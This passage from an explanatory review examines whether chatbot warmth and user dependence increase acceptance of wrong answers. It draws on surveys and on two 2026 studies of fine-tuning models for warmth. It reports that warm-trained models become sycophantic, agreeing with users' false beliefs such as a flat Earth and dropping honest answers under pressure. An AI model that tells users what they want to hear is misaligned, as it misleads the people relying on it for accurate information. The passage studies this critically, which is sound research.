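They also asked about 15 features of chatbots' design. Only one, how the chatbot validates or supports the user's thoughts and feelings, clearly separated the two groups. Dependent users said it somewhat increased their use. This could matter for factual answers if a chatbot that supports people's feelings also agrees with their mistakes. One dependent user turned to chatbots to double-check things for reassurance, and a chatbot that tends to agree would reassure this user even when they were wrong.

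Dependent users may also accept more errors simply because they ask more often. The typical dependent user opened a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the typical non-dependent user.

### Does enjoyment come before trust?

Enjoying a chatbot may make people trust it. Trusting a chatbot may instead make it more enjoyable to use, since having to doubt it is tiring. Or heavy use may increase both enjoyment and trust, as people get used to the chatbot and learn what it does well.

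Like the other surveys that questioned people only once, these can't settle the order. Zhang and Sreepada acknowledge that seeking information might create attachment.

Surveys can say a little more about heavy use. If it were the only reason that enjoyment and trust go together, their correlation should be about equal to the correlation between enjoyment and use multiplied by the one between use and trust. In the data from Lee and colleagues, that would be

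$$0.25 \times 0.42 \approx 0.11$$

The actual correlation was 0.37, so heavy use seems to explain only a small part of it. However, at least one of the three items on use was about using ChatGPT in class, so the score may miss students who chatted with it for hours outside class. Zhang and Sreepada's result also suggests that heavy use isn't the whole explanation, because attachment still predicted trust among people who sought information equally often. Neither result rules out that trust came first.

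Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can give better evidence of whether enjoyment or trust comes first. If enjoyment in March predicts a rise in trust by June, but trust in March doesn't predict a rise in enjoyment, then enjoyment probably comes first. Xu and Li's two surveys of voice assistant users had this design, but they compared practical and social use. A panel can still mislead if something else changes between surveys. A company might release a better model in April that people both enjoy and trust more.

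*The Decision to Verify* provides the best evidence on whether friendliness itself affects belief. In its experiment, a randomly assigned warm style roughly doubled the odds that people accepted a wrong answer, and the random assignment makes differences in earlier trust or use an unlikely explanation. But a friendly style is not the same as enjoyment, and the participants had come for a paid quiz rather than for company.

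Researchers could separate all three explanations by giving people a chatbot for several weeks and randomly varying both its warmth and how much they use it, while keeping its facts the same. They could also tell some participants about its errors and see whether they enjoy it less. Measuring whether participants accept planted errors would be better than using a trust score.

### When warmth changes the answers

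So far the chatbot has given everyone the same facts, but training a chatbot to be good company may change the facts it gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned each of the five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained the finished models further on those examples.

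They then put the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine to the original and warm versions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.) The gap depended on what else was in the user's message:

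| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Only the question** | 7.4 |
| **The question, with admiration or deference** | 5.2 |
| **The question, with sadness** | 11.9 |
| **The question, with a false belief** | 11.0 |
| **The question, with a false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

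Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistaken views sycophancy. It matters most for people with a social motive, because they have more reason to mention their feelings and opinions. If the commuter types that it has been a horrible day and that the date was surely 1907, a warm model is more likely to agree. Ou and colleagues' interviewees assessed answers that violated their expectations. The commuter is unlikely to notice the error because the answer confirms what they already thought.

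Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone didn't seem to explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the extra errors.

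### The dispute over warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the original comparison should have included, as a control, models trained on the same conversations without any rewriting. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

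| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge (TriviaQA)** | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| **Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)** | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| **Medical knowledge (MedQA)** | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

On average, the warm rewriting did no extra harm. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long, rambling conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. But the results varied considerably. On general knowledge, the warm version scored 4 points lower than the unrewritten one for two models and 9 points higher for the third.

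This is a serious objection to the size of the original effect, but it doesn't rule out warmth as a cause. If the conversations alone caused the problem, Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models should have got worse too. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations and had no cold version. Until someone trains cold, warm and unrewritten versions of the same models, it will be hard to say which team is right.

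Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. They hadn't trained the model to be warm, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the drop. Part of it may come from the scoring, which required an answer to match the expected one, so a chatty reply could fail even if it contained the right fact. The score didn't fall when they instructed the model to be warm only about emotional matters.

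In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on fewer examples, chosen to resemble the tests. Training for warmth then barely affected general knowledge, but scores fell by 9 to 23 points on an honesty test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. The warm models may have retained the correct information but become less likely to give it when the user wanted a different answer.

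Shi and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any extra training, the three models resisted the user's view only about 4% to 6% of the time on the sycophancy test, so they could hardly get worse. Both teams also used models that are now old, and most were much smaller than those behind current chatbots. The size of the effect in today's products is unknown, and neither team tested whether people believed the answers.

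Together, the two effects of warmth could roughly double the share of a chatbot's answers that are both wrong and accepted. Suppose a plain chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong and people accept 35% of those wrong answers, the estimate for a typical person with the neutral chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*. Then 7% of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. If a warm style raises acceptance of wrong answers to 53%, as in that experiment, the share rises to 10.6%. If warmth also raises the error rate by 7.4 percentage points, to 27.4%, the share rises to about 14.5%.

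Users don't have to want company for this to happen. An analyst who only needs to look up a date gets the same warm chatbot as someone who is lonely, and may accept the same extra errors. A survey comparing the two would find no difference in belief by motive, even though the chatbot's friendliness had misled both.
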